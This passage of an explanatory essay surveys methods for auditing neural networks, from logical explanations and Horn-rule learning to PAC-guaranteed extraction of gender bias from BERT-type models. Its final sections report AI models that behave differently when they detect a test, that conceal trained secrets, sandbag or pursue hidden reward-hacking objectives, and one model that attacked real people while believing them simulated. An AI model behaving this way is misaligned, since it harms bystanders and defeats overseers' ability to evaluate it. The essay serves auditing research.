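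In Labbaf and colleagues' tests, larger images hardly slowed the interpolation method, because it calls the solver once rather than once per pixel. Extra layers slowed it considerably. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, attribute this slowdown to an encoding that gives the solver no information about how the network behaves on the chosen input. Running the network on that input is easy and reveals every neuron's phase, which they use in two ways.

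Guiding a neuron means setting the solver to try the neuron's known phase first. The solver can still try the other phase, so guidance can change how long the proof takes and which proof it finds, but not whether the explanation is correct.

Fixing a neuron in one phase removes the other phase from the formula. This alone would be unsound, because the formula would then describe a different network. Kolárik and colleagues restore soundness by adding the condition for the fixed phase to the explanation, and they prove that the resulting explanation holds for the original network.

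Fixing a neuron's phase can make a summary incomplete, as it does for the lender's network. For an applicant with x₁ = 0.2 and x₂ = 0.3, the neuron is inactive and the result is negative. With the neuron fixed as inactive, h is always 0 and every result is negative, so the only condition left is the one for the phase, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1. This condition is sufficient for refusal, but it omits all the refused applicants whose scores add up to between 1 and 1.5.

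A hybrid method fixes the phases of only some neurons. It looks for a slightly altered input that the network puts in a different class, and leaves free every neuron whose phase differs between the original and altered inputs. Those neurons are the most likely to affect the class boundary.

Kolárik and colleagues tested these options on three image datasets and the two medical ones, with 100 inputs from each. The networks had 50 neurons per hidden layer and up to 14 layers for images or 8 for medical data. Each explanation had a time limit of 5 to 15 minutes. The original encoding timed out on every input once networks reached four layers. Guiding all the neurons worked substantially better. Fixing them all worked best on the medical data and on traffic signs, but it timed out on deeper networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. The hybrid was usually the best or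 second best. VeriX, a leading tool for abductive explanations, was slightly faster than all of these only on the heart-attack data. With 200 neurons per layer, many more attempts timed out.

Surprisingly, fixing neurons didn't make the explanations narrower on heart-attack networks with one to four layers. Every explanation from the fully fixed encoding covered at least as much as the corresponding one from the guided encoding. Kolárik and colleagues suggest that the region in which all neurons keep their phases is still large, and that interpolation generalises more easily within it because the constraints are simpler. But this comparison used an interpolation algorithm that stays fairly close to the original input. With algorithms that produce weaker conditions, the two encodings' regions often overlapped without either containing the other.

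Faster computation has not made the explanations shorter. An explanation can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, compared with a few kilobytes for VeriX. A program can still use such a large formula, for example to find in a few seconds how far each pixel of a digit can darken without changing the digit's class. The formula gives an auditor a certified region that she can query by computer, but she would need another method to turn it into a statement for a report.

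### Interpolants with probabilities

McMillan (2020), in *Bayesian Interpolants as Explanations for Neural Inferences*, had earlier obtained very short explanations by replacing proof with statistics. Let A be the statement that the input is a certain image and B the statement that the network classifies it as a 7. The auditor chooses a set of neurons as the vocabulary. A statement I about those neurons is a Bayesian interpolant if

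P(I | A) ≥ α and P(B | I) ≥ α

where α is a chosen level of certainty, such as 0.98. The first condition means that I holds for this image. The second means that among all images for which I holds, the network classifies at least 98% as a 7. This share is the precision of I. McMillan also measures recall, the share of images classified as 7 for which I holds.

The search tries thresholds for every neuron, such as "neuron 76 is at least 3.5", and picks the condition that best predicts the answer on a set of images. It adds further conditions until it reaches the required precision. McMillan applied it to a layer of 4,732 units in an MNIST network. For the digit 7, about three conditions were enough on average. Precision was 0.982 and recall was 0.123, so each explanation applied to roughly one in eight of the images the network classified as a 7.

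Repeating the procedure between the pixels and this layer gave explanations that used, on average, 12.4 of the 784 pixels. On 40,000 new images, their precision was 0.996. But their average recall was only 0.005, and 51% of the explanations applied to none of the new images, so the precision of that 51% is unknown. Both steps together took 2.8 seconds per image.

These explanations are short enough to read, but they hold only for images like those in the data. A network can behave very differently on images that someone has designed, such as the drawing of a one that counted as a zero. McMillan also stresses that the explanations are statistical, not causal, so the chosen neurons might merely be correlated with the answer.

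He suggests using them to judge fairness, since a decision may be acceptable if an explanation predicts it well from variables that people consider a rational basis for it. This test is too easy to pass. In the city with the credit union, a rule about addresses and banks predicted refusals perfectly without mentioning group G, yet it singled out exactly the members of G.

### Larger networks and transformers

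De Palma and colleagues analysed the largest network in this line of work, which has about 230,000 ReLUs and 17.2 million parameters. They computed abductive explanations in which the pixels outside the explanation may vary only within a fixed distance of their original values. The usual procedure adds a pixel to the explanation whenever the verifier runs out of time. On this network, that produced large explanations with no way to tell which pixels mattered. De Palma and colleagues instead list the unresolved pixels separately and let them vary in later checks, which makes it easier to find changes that alter the class.

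On three MNIST images, their method took an average of 74 minutes per image, which is a lot of computation for a result that covers only the surroundings of one image. About 327 of the 784 pixels could vary together by up to a quarter of the full brightness range without changing the class. Letting any one of 207 others vary as well could change the class, and the method could not resolve the remaining 249.

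No one appears to have published a uniform interpolant for even a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models. OpenAI's gpt-oss has almost 7,000 times as many parameters as the network that De Palma and colleagues analysed, and the exact elimination by Ren and colleagues stopped at 300 ReLUs in a tiny region. Transformers also multiply activations by one another and use exponentials, which linear arithmetic can't describe exactly. Kolárik and colleagues propose putting linear bounds around such functions. The resulting sufficient conditions would still be sound, but a summary derived from the bounds could miss commitments of the real network.

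Even an exact formula for a language model would be written in terms of tokens and activations, so the auditor would still have to match her concepts to them.

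## Learning summaries by questioning the network

An auditor who can't see a network's weights can still submit cases to it and build a summary from its outputs. Dana Angluin worked out the theory of this kind of learning in the 1980s. In her framework, a learner tries to identify an unknown target by sending two kinds of query to an oracle, which in an audit is the network. In a membership query, the learner submits one case and gets back the network's classification. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete summary. The oracle either confirms that the summary matches the network on every case or returns a counterexample, a case on which the two disagree.

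Suppose a lender's network has thirty yes-or-no inputs and approves every combination except one. With membership queries alone, a learner may have to try more than a billion combinations to find the exception. An equivalence query with the hypothesis "the network approves every combination" returns the exception immediately, because it is the only counterexample. But the learner can't choose which counterexamples it gets, so equivalence queries alone may produce a long series of unhelpful ones.

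Neither kind of query alone guarantees learning Horn rules in polynomial time, but Angluin, Michael Frazier and Leonard Pitt showed in 1992 that the two together do. Horn rules also suit an auditor because they read as plain if-then statements and a program can quickly work out what follows from them. In *Exact Learning of Lightweight Description Logic Ontologies*, Konev, Lutz and colleagues (2017) prove that neither kind of query alone guarantees polynomial-time learning for several description logics either.

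### What Horn rules leave out

From here on, we write a case as the set of statements that are true of it. For example, {N, D} represents an applicant who lives in a listed area, has missed a payment and doesn't get the loan, because A is not in the set.

If two cases satisfy a Horn rule, their intersection does too. Take a rule with conditions P and conclusion q, and suppose the intersection contains all of P. Then both cases contain P, so both contain q, and so does the intersection. Conversely, for any collection of cases that is closed under intersection, some set of Horn rules describes exactly that collection.

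The Horn envelope of a formula is the strongest set of Horn rules it implies. The interpretations that satisfy the envelope are those that satisfy the formula, plus all their intersections. For "a or b", the satisfying interpretations are {a}, {b} and {a, b}. The intersection of {a} and {b} is the empty set, and adding it gives all four possible interpretations. The envelope therefore excludes nothing, so "a or b" implies no informative Horn rule, even though it rules out the empty set.

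The small lending network that uses only addresses shows what the envelope can lose. The network's strongest summary in N and A is A ↔ ¬N, which means that the lender approves nobody from a listed area and everybody else. The envelope keeps the first part, which is the Horn rule N ∧ A → ⊥ (⊥ stands for "false"), but loses the second, which amounts to "N or A" and is not a Horn rule.

What the envelope loses depends on how the auditor names things. If she replaces N with E, for "lives elsewhere", the summary becomes A ↔ E, which is a pair of Horn rules, so the envelope loses nothing. Uniform interpolants don't depend on naming in this way, because swapping a symbol for its opposite changes only their wording. She could also include both N and E in her vocabulary, which lets her express both claims as Horn rules, but this can make the summary much harder to learn.

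### The Horn envelope algorithm

Blum, Koudijs and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Horn Envelopes via Queries from Language Models*, adapted the 1992 algorithm to networks that don't follow Horn rules. Suppose the lending network has one more input, L, for a loan elsewhere, which it ignores. A case now assigns true or false to each of N, D, L and A. It is a positive example if the network's decision on N, D and L matches A, and a negative example otherwise, so running the network answers a membership query. {N, D} is positive because the network refuses that applicant. {D} is negative because the network approves people from elsewhere even if they have missed a payment.

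The learner starts with no rules. The oracle might return these counterexamples:

| Round | Counterexample | Type | Rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {D} | negative | D → ⊥ |
| 2 | {D, A} | positive | D → A |
| 3 | {N, D} | positive | D → (N ∨ L ∨ A) |
| 4 | {N, D, A} | negative | D → (N ∨ L ∨ A); N ∧ D ∧ A → ⊥ |
| 5 | {N, L, A} | negative | D → (N ∨ L ∨ A); N ∧ A → ⊥ |

When the learner adds a negative example to its list, it adopts the strongest Horn rule that excludes the example and fits all the positive examples so far. In round 1 there are no positive examples, so it adopts D → ⊥, "nobody has missed a payment", which is far too strong. Later positive examples that contain D weaken the rule by reducing its conclusion to what they have in common, which is A after round 2.

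In round 3, {D} is the intersection of the two positive examples {D, A} and {N, D}, so no Horn rule that is true of the network can exclude it. Blum and colleagues call {D} a non-Horn negative example. The learner moves it to a separate list and excludes it with a rule that rejects only this case: if D is true, at least one of N, L and A must also be true. That rule isn't Horn and won't appear in the output, but it stops the oracle from returning {D} again.

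The 1992 algorithm has no such list. It would have no rules left after round 3. The oracle could then return the same three counterexamples in the same order, and the learner could repeat these rounds forever.

Round 5 shows why the learner intersects negative examples. It already has the negative example {N, D, A}, which shares N and A with the new one, so it makes a membership query about {N, A}. The network refuses everyone from a listed area, so {N, A} is negative too. The learner replaces {N, D, A} with this smaller set, which removes the irrelevant condition D from the rule. If {N, A} had been positive, the learner would have kept both examples and built a rule from each. After the replacement, the learner's rules have the same Horn consequences as the network, so the oracle answers yes and the learner outputs N ∧ A → ⊥.

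The number of questions needed depends on v, the number of symbols; r, the number of rules in the envelope (counting rules with the same conditions as one); and k, the number of non-Horn negative examples. The proof by Blum and colleagues allows about (2v + 1)(r + k) counterexamples and at most (v + 1)(r + k)² membership queries. For a network that follows ten Horn rules exactly over thirty symbols, k is 0, so the limits are only about 610 counterexamples and 3,100 membership queries.

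k can be very large even when the network is simple. In the example it is 4, because the network would approve all four kinds of applicant that have neither N nor A. Each further input that the network ignores doubles k. With thirty symbols it is 2²⁸, about 268 million, although the network's decisions still depend only on addresses. An adversarial oracle could return these cases one at a time. A real source of counterexamples may be less adversarial, and *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (2026) studies such oracles, along with learners that stop before they have identified the target exactly.

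A fundamentally faster algorithm is unlikely. Blum and colleagues prove that learning envelopes in polynomial time is at least as hard as learning any propositional formula written as a set of clauses, which researchers consider hard. Their proof gives every symbol a partner that stands for its opposite, like N and E, which turns every clause into a Horn rule. A fast algorithm for learning envelopes could therefore learn any such formula quickly too.

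Rina Dechter and Judea Pearl pointed out in 1992 that if intersections add a great many cases, the envelope is a poor approximation, so the slow cases are the ones where there is least to gain. This only partly reassures an auditor. In the thirty-symbol example, a third of the cases that the envelope allows are wrong, but she would still want to know that the lender refuses everyone from a listed area.

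### Sampling instead of equivalence queries

Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a large network, because doing so would require comparing the network with the summary on every possible case. Learners instead draw a batch of random cases and ask a membership query about each. If the network and the summary disagree on a case, the learner uses it as a counterexample. If they agree on the whole batch, the learner stops.

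Leslie Valiant's framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, from 1984, says what a clean batch is worth. The measure is fidelity, the probability that the summary agrees with the network on a case drawn from some stated distribution. Suppose a summary disagrees with the network with a probability of more than ε. The chance that it still agrees on all of m independent cases is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−εm). If the learner can choose from |H| summaries, the chance that any summary this bad survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). To keep that below δ, the learner needs

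m ≥ (1/ε) ln(|H|/δ)

For example, an auditor might write down 20 candidate rules and let the learner select any combination of them, so |H| = 2²⁰. With ε = δ = 0.05, the bound is 20 × ln(2²⁰/0.05), or about 337.2, so she needs 338 cases. With probability at least 95%, every selection of rules that agrees with the network on all 338 cases has fidelity of at least 95%.

Most of those cases are needed because the learner chooses among a million summaries after seeing the answers. An auditor testing one existing summary on fresh cases needs only 59, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. According to *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), algorithms designed for exact learning also work for PAC learning if the learner can still ask membership queries.

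A PAC guarantee does not protect against rare behaviour. If the network does something with a probability of 0.001, the chance that none of the 338 cases shows it is 0.999³³⁸, or about 71%. It takes 2,995 cases to see it at least once with 95% probability. To guarantee that any surviving summary is wrong at most one time in a thousand, the auditor needs 16,859 cases. No sample she could feasibly test would be large enough to catch a hidden trigger that works on one input in a billion.

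### Nurses, footballers and BERT

Blum and colleagues tried their approach on the base and large versions of BERT and RoBERTa, four language models from 2018 and 2019 that predict a missing word in a sentence. The models had to fill the blank in "___ was born [period] in [continent] and is a [occupation]". They chose between "he" and "she" and gave almost no probability to "they".

Each case consisted of 26 Boolean variables: five periods of birth, nine continents, ten occupations and two genders. At most one variable in each category could be true. For a membership query, a program turned the case into a sentence, using a phrase such as "an unknown place" when no variable in a category was true. It then checked whether the model's pronoun matched the gender.

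The researchers started with the 60 occupations that earlier work found to be the most gender-biased in BERT-base. They collected real people in those jobs from Wikidata, an open database, and measured the average difference between the probabilities of "he" and "she". They then picked ten occupations with a clear bias. For the sentence about one of the real people, a male nurse born in Germany in 1905, a model gave "she" a probability of 0.786 and "he" 0.070.

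They simulated equivalence queries with random cases, stopped the learner after 50, 100 or 200 of them, and ran each setting ten times. With 200, the following rules appeared in all ten runs:

| Model | Never "she" for a | Never "he" for a |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | banker, diplomat, footballer, lawyer, mathematician, priest | nurse |
| BERT-large | banker, diplomat, footballer, mathematician, priest | dancer, nurse, singer |
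| RoBERTa-base | banker, diplomat, footballer, lawyer, mathematician, priest | nurse |
| RoBERTa-large | banker, footballer, lawyer, mathematician, priest | dancer, fashion designer, nurse |

In the learner's notation, the first entry is banker ∧ female → ⊥. All four models share the five rules about bankers, footballers, mathematicians, priests and nurses. Blum and colleagues point out that the base models exclude women outright even from occupations with a milder bias, but exclude men outright only from nursing, the most strongly biased case.

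With 100 equivalence queries, almost every rule found in at least seven runs linked an occupation to a gender and nothing else. With 200, more detailed rules appeared. For example, in all ten runs on BERT-large, "she" was possible for a lawyer only if the sentence gave Australia as the place of birth.

The rules match what the researchers found by comparing pronoun probabilities directly, and the method could also have found links to periods or places. The study measures reliability by how often a rule recurs over ten runs, but it doesn't report fidelity, so readers can't tell how often the complete set of rules agrees with a model.

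Recurrence is a weak substitute, because the learner always adopts the strongest rule that no positive example has yet refuted, so it may report rules that are too strong if it stops early. With 100 equivalence queries, seven of ten runs on RoBERTa-large produced the rule that every male singer was born before 1875. With 200, that rule appeared in fewer than seven runs, while a narrower one, that no male singer was born between 1951 and 1970, appeared in eight. The extra queries had probably turned up a counterexample to the first rule.

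The rules also don't show how strong a preference is. A membership answer records only which pronoun was more probable, so the rule "never 'he' for a nurse" would be the same even if the model had given "she" a probability of 0.41 and "he" 0.40 every time. Blum and colleagues paraphrase their rules as stereotypes such as "nurses are women", but strictly the rules describe which of two words is more probable in one sentence.

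The template produces only 660 different sentences, counting the "unknown" options. An auditor could have tested all of them on each model to get the exact answer, whereas one run with 200 equivalence queries took between 12 and 16 hours. The study is best seen as a demonstration of a method that would be useful mainly for templates with far too many sentences to test them all.

### Trees and automata

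Researchers were turning networks into something readable long before these language models existed. In *Symbolic Knowledge Extraction and Injection with Sub-symbolic Predictors*, Ciatto, Sabbatini and colleagues (2024) found 132 methods for extracting symbolic knowledge from trained predictors. Many produce decision trees, which apply one test after another to a case until they reach an answer. An influential early example is Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik's Trepan, from 1995. It generated new examples that would reach a particular branch of the tree and used the network to label them, so it didn't run short of data further down. Others have extracted trees or rules from networks for credit scoring, medicine and traffic signals.

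Researchers have extracted automata from networks that read sequences. An automaton is a machine that moves between a finite number of states as it reads one symbol at a time. Angluin's 1987 algorithm L* learns an automaton by testing which beginnings of a sequence are interchangeable. Suppose the target accepts every string of 0s and 1s that ends in 0. Whatever you append to "0" and "10", the target accepts either both results or neither, so the two beginnings belong to the same state. But it accepts "0" and rejects "1", so those need different states, and an automaton with two states is enough for this target.

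*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (2026) notes that a finite number of membership answers generally cannot determine how a target treats all possible strings, so L* also needs equivalence queries. More informative answers can reduce the number of queries. In *Example-Free Learning of Regular Languages with Prefix Queries*, Fernando, Rubin and Gopinath (2025) learn which inputs a program accepts by also using the point at which it rejects an invalid input. This method needs fewer queries than L* for most languages of practical interest.

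In 2018 Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav applied L* to recurrent neural networks. Ozaki writes in *Actively Learning from Machine Learning Models with Queries and Counterexamples* that some networks did not behave like any finite automaton, the same obstacle the Horn learners met. Ozaki also cautions that an extracted tree can describe a model's overall behaviour without explaining how the model works internally.

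### Decision trees with a PAC guarantee

In *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024) returned to the pronoun study to supply the missing guarantee. Their program, TrePAC, draws a random sample of sentences, queries the model on each, and grows a tree by repeatedly choosing the question that best separates "he" from "she". They used the same four models and the same template with eight occupations, including boxer, industrialist and violinist.

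A small tree rarely fits every answer in the sample, so they wanted a bound that tolerates up to k mistakes (k no longer counts non-Horn examples). Their theorem gives one, but its proof has a gap. The proof derives a condition on m that contains the term k × ln(em/k), then replaces the m inside the logarithm with k/ε. Since m is at least k/ε, this weakens the condition, so a sample can meet the new condition without meeting the original. Another step assumes that ε ≥ εʲ for every j ≥ 0, which is false at j = 0, where ε⁰ is 1.

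For example, when k = 0, ε = δ = 0.05 and |H| = 2²⁰, the theorem requires 278 cases, while the classical bound requires 338. An auditor would do better to add up the binomial probabilities directly, which gives about 570 cases for up to five mistakes. The same calculation shows that the sample used for the results below was large enough for the modest guarantee that Ozaki and colleagues wanted, with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1.

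That sample had 409 sentences, and the trees had up to ten questions. The template with eight occupations produces only 360 sentences, so the researchers could also check the trees against every one of them. These are averages over ten runs:

| Model | Sentences on which tree and model disagree | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 14.5 | 96.0% |
| BERT-large | 3.2 | 99.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 20.2 | 94.4% |
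| RoBERTa-large | 9.8 | 97.3% |

Fidelity was far above the guaranteed 80%. Occupation mattered most in the trees, ahead of period and place. The rule "nurse → female" made up half of the most frequent rules, followed by "industrialist → male" at 18%, "footballer → male" at 16% and "boxer → male" at 12%. A different method with a known error therefore found much the same bias.

The guarantee was unnecessary here, since a sample of 409 drawn from 360 sentences contains many repeats and requires more questions than asking about each sentence once. Questioning took about 11 minutes for the base models and 21 for the large ones, while growing the tree took less than a thousandth of a second. This is encouraging for larger problems, because the sample size depends on the number of possible trees, not the number of sentences.

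### Questioning newer language models

Models that answer questions in conversation allow a more direct approach. Magnini, Squarcialupi and colleagues (2025), in *Actively Learning EL Terminologies from Large Language Models*, built a program that questions such a model and summarises what it learns in the language EL, the simple description logic from the elephant example. The user supplies the vocabulary. The program first asks about pairs of concepts, for example "Can algae be considered a subcategory of plant?" It then generates random statements, asks the model whether each is true, and compares the answers with its summary. When they disagree, it asks follow-up questions to turn the counterexample into a short and informative rule.

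The number of random statements comes from the classical bound, with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1. The calculation uses the number of possible statements of four simple forms and assumes that the summary consists of a known number of them. Ten concepts and two roles give 1,500 possible statements, and a summary of ten statements then requires a sample of 378 random statements.

Magnini and colleagues found that some language models tend to answer "true" to any long question, so their program removes redundant conditions and splits a question into several short ones where this is logically valid. A model may also give a different answer when asked again, so the program keeps the first answer and never repeats a question. It treats any reply that contains neither "true" nor "false" as "false".

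The most consequential choice is that the program records a statement as true if it follows from others the model affirms, even when the model denies it. The summary therefore describes what the model's answers imply, which isn't always what the model would answer. An auditor should keep a list of the answers the program overrides, since those may be the most interesting.

Magnini and colleagues evaluate their program by testing whether it can reconstruct human-written ontologies, including parts of GALEN, a medical ontology. Ozaki reports that an earlier version of this work found a statistical correlation between such ontologies and the models' answers. This shows that the models have learned something about the subject, but it isn't evidence that the summaries are faithful to the models, because a summary that accurately recorded a model's mistakes would score badly.

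Konev and colleagues prove that no learner can identify every EL ontology with a polynomial number of queries of polynomial size, even if the ontology contains no circular definitions. A learner can identify an ontology in polynomial time if every rule's conclusion is a single named concept. So an auditor who wants a firm limit on the number of questions has to use a more restricted language for her summary.

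Learners ask fewer questions by inferring some answers from others, so a single wrong answer can lead to more. *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?* (2026) analyses this for rules that the questioner already holds. With simple implications such as G → N, and questions in random order, one error does no more damage on average than if the questioner asked about every fact separately. This result does not hold for Horn rules with several conditions. If many rules share one condition, a wrong answer about it can make many conclusions wrong.

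*GOFAI meets Generative AI* (2025) describes another way to get rules out of a language model. The method treats the model as an oracle that assigns a probability to each possible relation between two concepts, and it stores the relations whose probability is above a threshold as facts in Prolog, a logic programming language. The result is easy to inspect, but a fact that barely passed the threshold looks the same as one the model gave a probability near 1.

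### The choice of words and cases

Everything a learner finds out about a language model depends on how its questions are worded. Blum and colleagues cite earlier work by one of them, Samia Touileb, which found that changing the tense of a template alters the associations between gender and occupation. Their own rules may have the same problem. The template lists Australia and Oceania as separate places, and BERT-large's rule about lawyers allows "she" for someone born in "Australia" but not for someone born in "Oceania", which seems more likely to come from the wording than from anything the model learned about lawyers.

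The format of the answer can matter even more. In *Intercepting the Kangaroo* (2026), a language model had to propose rules for the meanings of difficult words in an invented language. The same model succeeded 30% of the time with one version of the prompt and the program that read its replies, 0% with the next, and 90% with a third that let it reason first and put its answer on the last line. An auditor who had only the second version would have concluded that the model couldn't do the task.

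One easy precaution is to ask every question in more than one way. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests models on sets of 4 to 128 Horn rules. Each set has two versions, one that puts each rule's conditions first and one that puts its conclusion first, and a model gets credit only if it answers both correctly. An auditor could similarly ask each membership query in two wordings and set aside any case where the answers differ. This would reduce coverage, but the learned rules would be less likely to describe a quirk of the template.

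The distribution of cases matters just as much, because fidelity is only defined relative to one. Blum and colleagues drew their cases at random from all permitted combinations, so a banker born in Africa before 1875 counted as much as one born in Europe after 1970. Fidelity on those cases could differ greatly from fidelity on the people a lender or employer actually deals with. Changing the distribution also changes what the learner finds. In *PAC learning of concept inclusions for ontology-mediated query answering* (2025), adapting the distribution of questions to the intended use helped the learned rules recover significantly more of the correct answers, and few of their answers were wrong.

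Drawing cases from real applicants can still hide errors about small groups. If members of G make up one applicant in a thousand, a summary can be wrong about every one of them and still have a fidelity of 99.9%. An auditor who can ask membership queries can avoid this problem by drawing a separate sample from G alone. If she finds no exception to G → ¬A among 59 randomly chosen members, she can be 95% confident that the network approves fewer than about one in twenty of G's members, provided it behaves the same under audit as in normal use.

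## Auditing language models that conceal what they know

An auditor who submits cases to a network learns how it treats the cases she submits. If the network can tell them from ordinary ones, it may treat ordinary ones differently. Suppose a lender's language model picks up signs of a test, such as invented applicants with suspiciously round incomes. Write T for "the application looks like a test", and consider only applicants who meet all the lender's written criteria:

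| G | T | The model's recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | approve |
| true | false | refuse |
| false | true | approve |
| false | false | approve |

All the auditor's cases fall in the rows where T is true, so she learns the summary A, "the model approves every qualified applicant", which has perfect fidelity on those cases. But the strongest summary of the whole table in terms of G and A is ¬G → A, which does not guarantee approval for members of G. Her summary is therefore unsound, and a larger sample from the same distribution would not correct it, because a PAC guarantee covers only the distribution that supplied the cases.

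### Unasked, denied or confined to a context

A model leaves some knowledge out of its answers only because nobody asks for it. For example, it may have learned that members of G live in the listed areas, but an auditor who asks only about repayments won't find this out. A larger vocabulary and more questions should fix this.

If a model denies what it knows, asking more questions of the same sort won't help. It may tell the auditor that it has no idea which group an applicant belongs to, then give advice that makes sense only for members of G. The auditor therefore has to compare what the model tells her with what it does.

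Knowledge can also affect behaviour in only some contexts, as in the table. Every answer she gets may then be accurate for the kind of conversation she is having.

A model's answers can be a poor guide to its behaviour even when it denies nothing. In July 2026, during a cyber evaluation at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. It often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. Models from other companies gave similar results. An auditor who had only asked whether the attack would hurt anyone would have misjudged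 what the model would do, even though its answer was correct.

### Models trained to keep a secret

To study denial under controlled conditions, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a fact while denying that they knew it. They built three kinds:

| Secret | How the model uses it | What the auditor has to guess |
|---|---|---|
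| a word, such as "gold" | gives hints about it | the word, in one guess |
| an instruction that the prompt contains in encoded form | obeys it while answering the user's question | the instruction, in five guesses |
| the user's gender | fits its advice to a woman, or to a man | male or female, in one guess |

The training data never stated the word or the gender, so the model had to infer them. In the examples for the "female" version, the answer to a question about iron is 18 mg a day for most women aged 19 to 50. In the "male" version, it is 8 mg.

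The researchers used a smaller language model to audit the larger one, because people will probably have to audit systems more capable than their tools. They told the auditor what type of secret to look for. In each trial, they gave it one prompt, one reply and the output of the technique they were testing.

Some techniques read the model's activations, either by translating them into the words they most resemble or by breaking them into features with short descriptions. Others use only text. One supplies the start of the model's reply, so that the most likely continuation is the secret. Another has the model write the user's next message, on the theory that it learned to keep secrets only when writing as the assistant.

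With ordinary prompts, an auditor can guess the secret from the replies alone, since hints about gold suggest that the secret is gold. The researchers compared only the internal techniques with this baseline, and information from the activations significantly improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. As a control, they extracted the same kind of information from the original models, which had no secret. This didn't help, except in the instruction setting, where the original model could already decode some of the instructions.

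Direct demands for the secret make the auditor's task harder, because the model usually refuses and a refusal gives the auditor no information. An auditor who sees only refusals can guess the gender no better than chance. The two text techniques raised the success rate above 90% for both the gender and the instruction. Internal techniques also beat the answers-only baseline in these two settings, but by less. Cywiński and colleagues suggest that a model can refuse without retrieving the secret, in which case its activations contain no trace of it.

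No method worked well for eliciting the secret word through direct questions. In preliminary tests, the researchers tried ten ways of starting the model's reply, and none produced the word. Training had strongly suppressed the English word specifically, and asking for it in another language noticeably improved the results.

A failed attempt to draw out a secret is poor evidence that the model has none. In the preliminary tests on gender, the ten ways of starting the reply had success rates from 44.6% to 88.0%, and three of them did no better than chance. An auditor could not have told from their wording which to choose.

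How a secret is trained into a model also affects how easy it is to find. In an earlier draft of the study, internal techniques looked much better at finding the secret word, but this advantage was an artefact of training almost entirely on conversations about the secret, which left obvious traces in the activations. The researchers then added at least ten times as many unrelated conversations. A secret learned over a long and varied training process might leave even fainter traces.

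### Asking about consequences

A model may deny a premise but still affirm what follows from it. Cywiński and colleagues wrote 400 questions with two possible answers, one correct for women and the other for men. One asks whether "my" recommended iron intake is above 15 mg a day or around 8 mg. None asks for the user's gender directly, and the user never reveals it.

The original models scored at or near chance on these indirect questions. The secret-keeping models did far better, roughly as well as an original model whose prompt stated the gender. The indirect questions therefore exposed a premise that the models denied when asked directly.

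In logical terms, the auditor supplies background facts that link the denied symbol to other symbols, and asks only about those other symbols. For a written theory, the definability test can find suitable questions. The same idea underlies the tests of implanted facts in which researchers asked for smart-oven software instead of a baking temperature.

However, this evidence is weaker than it looks. The researchers used the 400 questions to check that training had worked, and they had trained the models to give advice that fitted the gender, without training them to hide its consequences. They also knew to ask about gender. An auditor with no suspicion would mostly ask questions like the researchers' ordinary test prompts, such as how to improve one's posture at a desk, which seldom depend on gender.

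An inconsistent answer may also be an ordinary mistake, since models with nothing to conceal sometimes change their answers when a question is reworded. An auditor should therefore put the same questions to a comparable model without the suspected secret, as Cywiński and colleagues did, and look for a pattern across many questions.

A model that conceals a belief could also deny the belief's consequences, which would defeat questions about what it believes. But a lender's model that disadvantages group G has to do so in some of its recommendations. Testing those recommendations with pairs of applications that differ only in signs of group membership makes the bias harder to hide consistently. The method still fails if the model stops disadvantaging G whenever the applications look like a test.

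### From human teams to automated investigators

In an auditing game, one group of researchers plants a behaviour in a model and another group tries to find it without being told what it is. In a well-known game from 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a reward-hacking objective and conceal it, then gave the model to four teams. Three found the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) recount in *AuditBench*.

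Auditors who saw only text did worse in a game on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. AISI published the game in December 2025 as a comparison of ten detection methods, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models. Sandbagging is hard to detect by questioning because a model that can't solve a problem may give the same answer as one that pretends it can't.

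Auditing games with human teams are slow, and nobody can replay one after learning the secret. AuditBench replaces the teams with an automated investigator, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and supplies 56 models to investigate. Each model has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations about AI safety, or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents that describe it. They also trained every model not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method, so each behaviour appears in four models.

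The investigator questions a model at length and then names ten behaviours it might have. It succeeds if any of the ten is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools:

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| chat, plus raw text for the model to continue, in many automatically written versions | 58.0% |
| chat, plus the user's side of the conversation for the model to write, in many versions | 53.2% |
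| chat, plus replies that the tool starts for the model, in many versions | 51.6% |
| the same three techniques, but with the investigator writing its own versions | 34.5–35.0% |
| chat, plus an adjustment to the activations meant to make the model honest | 22.3% |

Internal tools, which have access to a model's activations, helped on the easiest models, whose behaviours were planted through documents and which had the milder training against confession. The average success rate on these models was 46.9% with an internal tool and 40.2% with chat alone. On models with the tougher training, internal tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points. The hardest models had the tougher training and had learned their behaviour from example conversations. Success on them averaged 22.2%, and no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

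More information can make an investigator less effective. The adjustment for honesty often made models output false confessions of misbehaviour, and the investigator then wasted effort following them up. In other cases the investigator didn't use what it had. In two thirds of the runs where it could write raw text for the model to continue, it never did.

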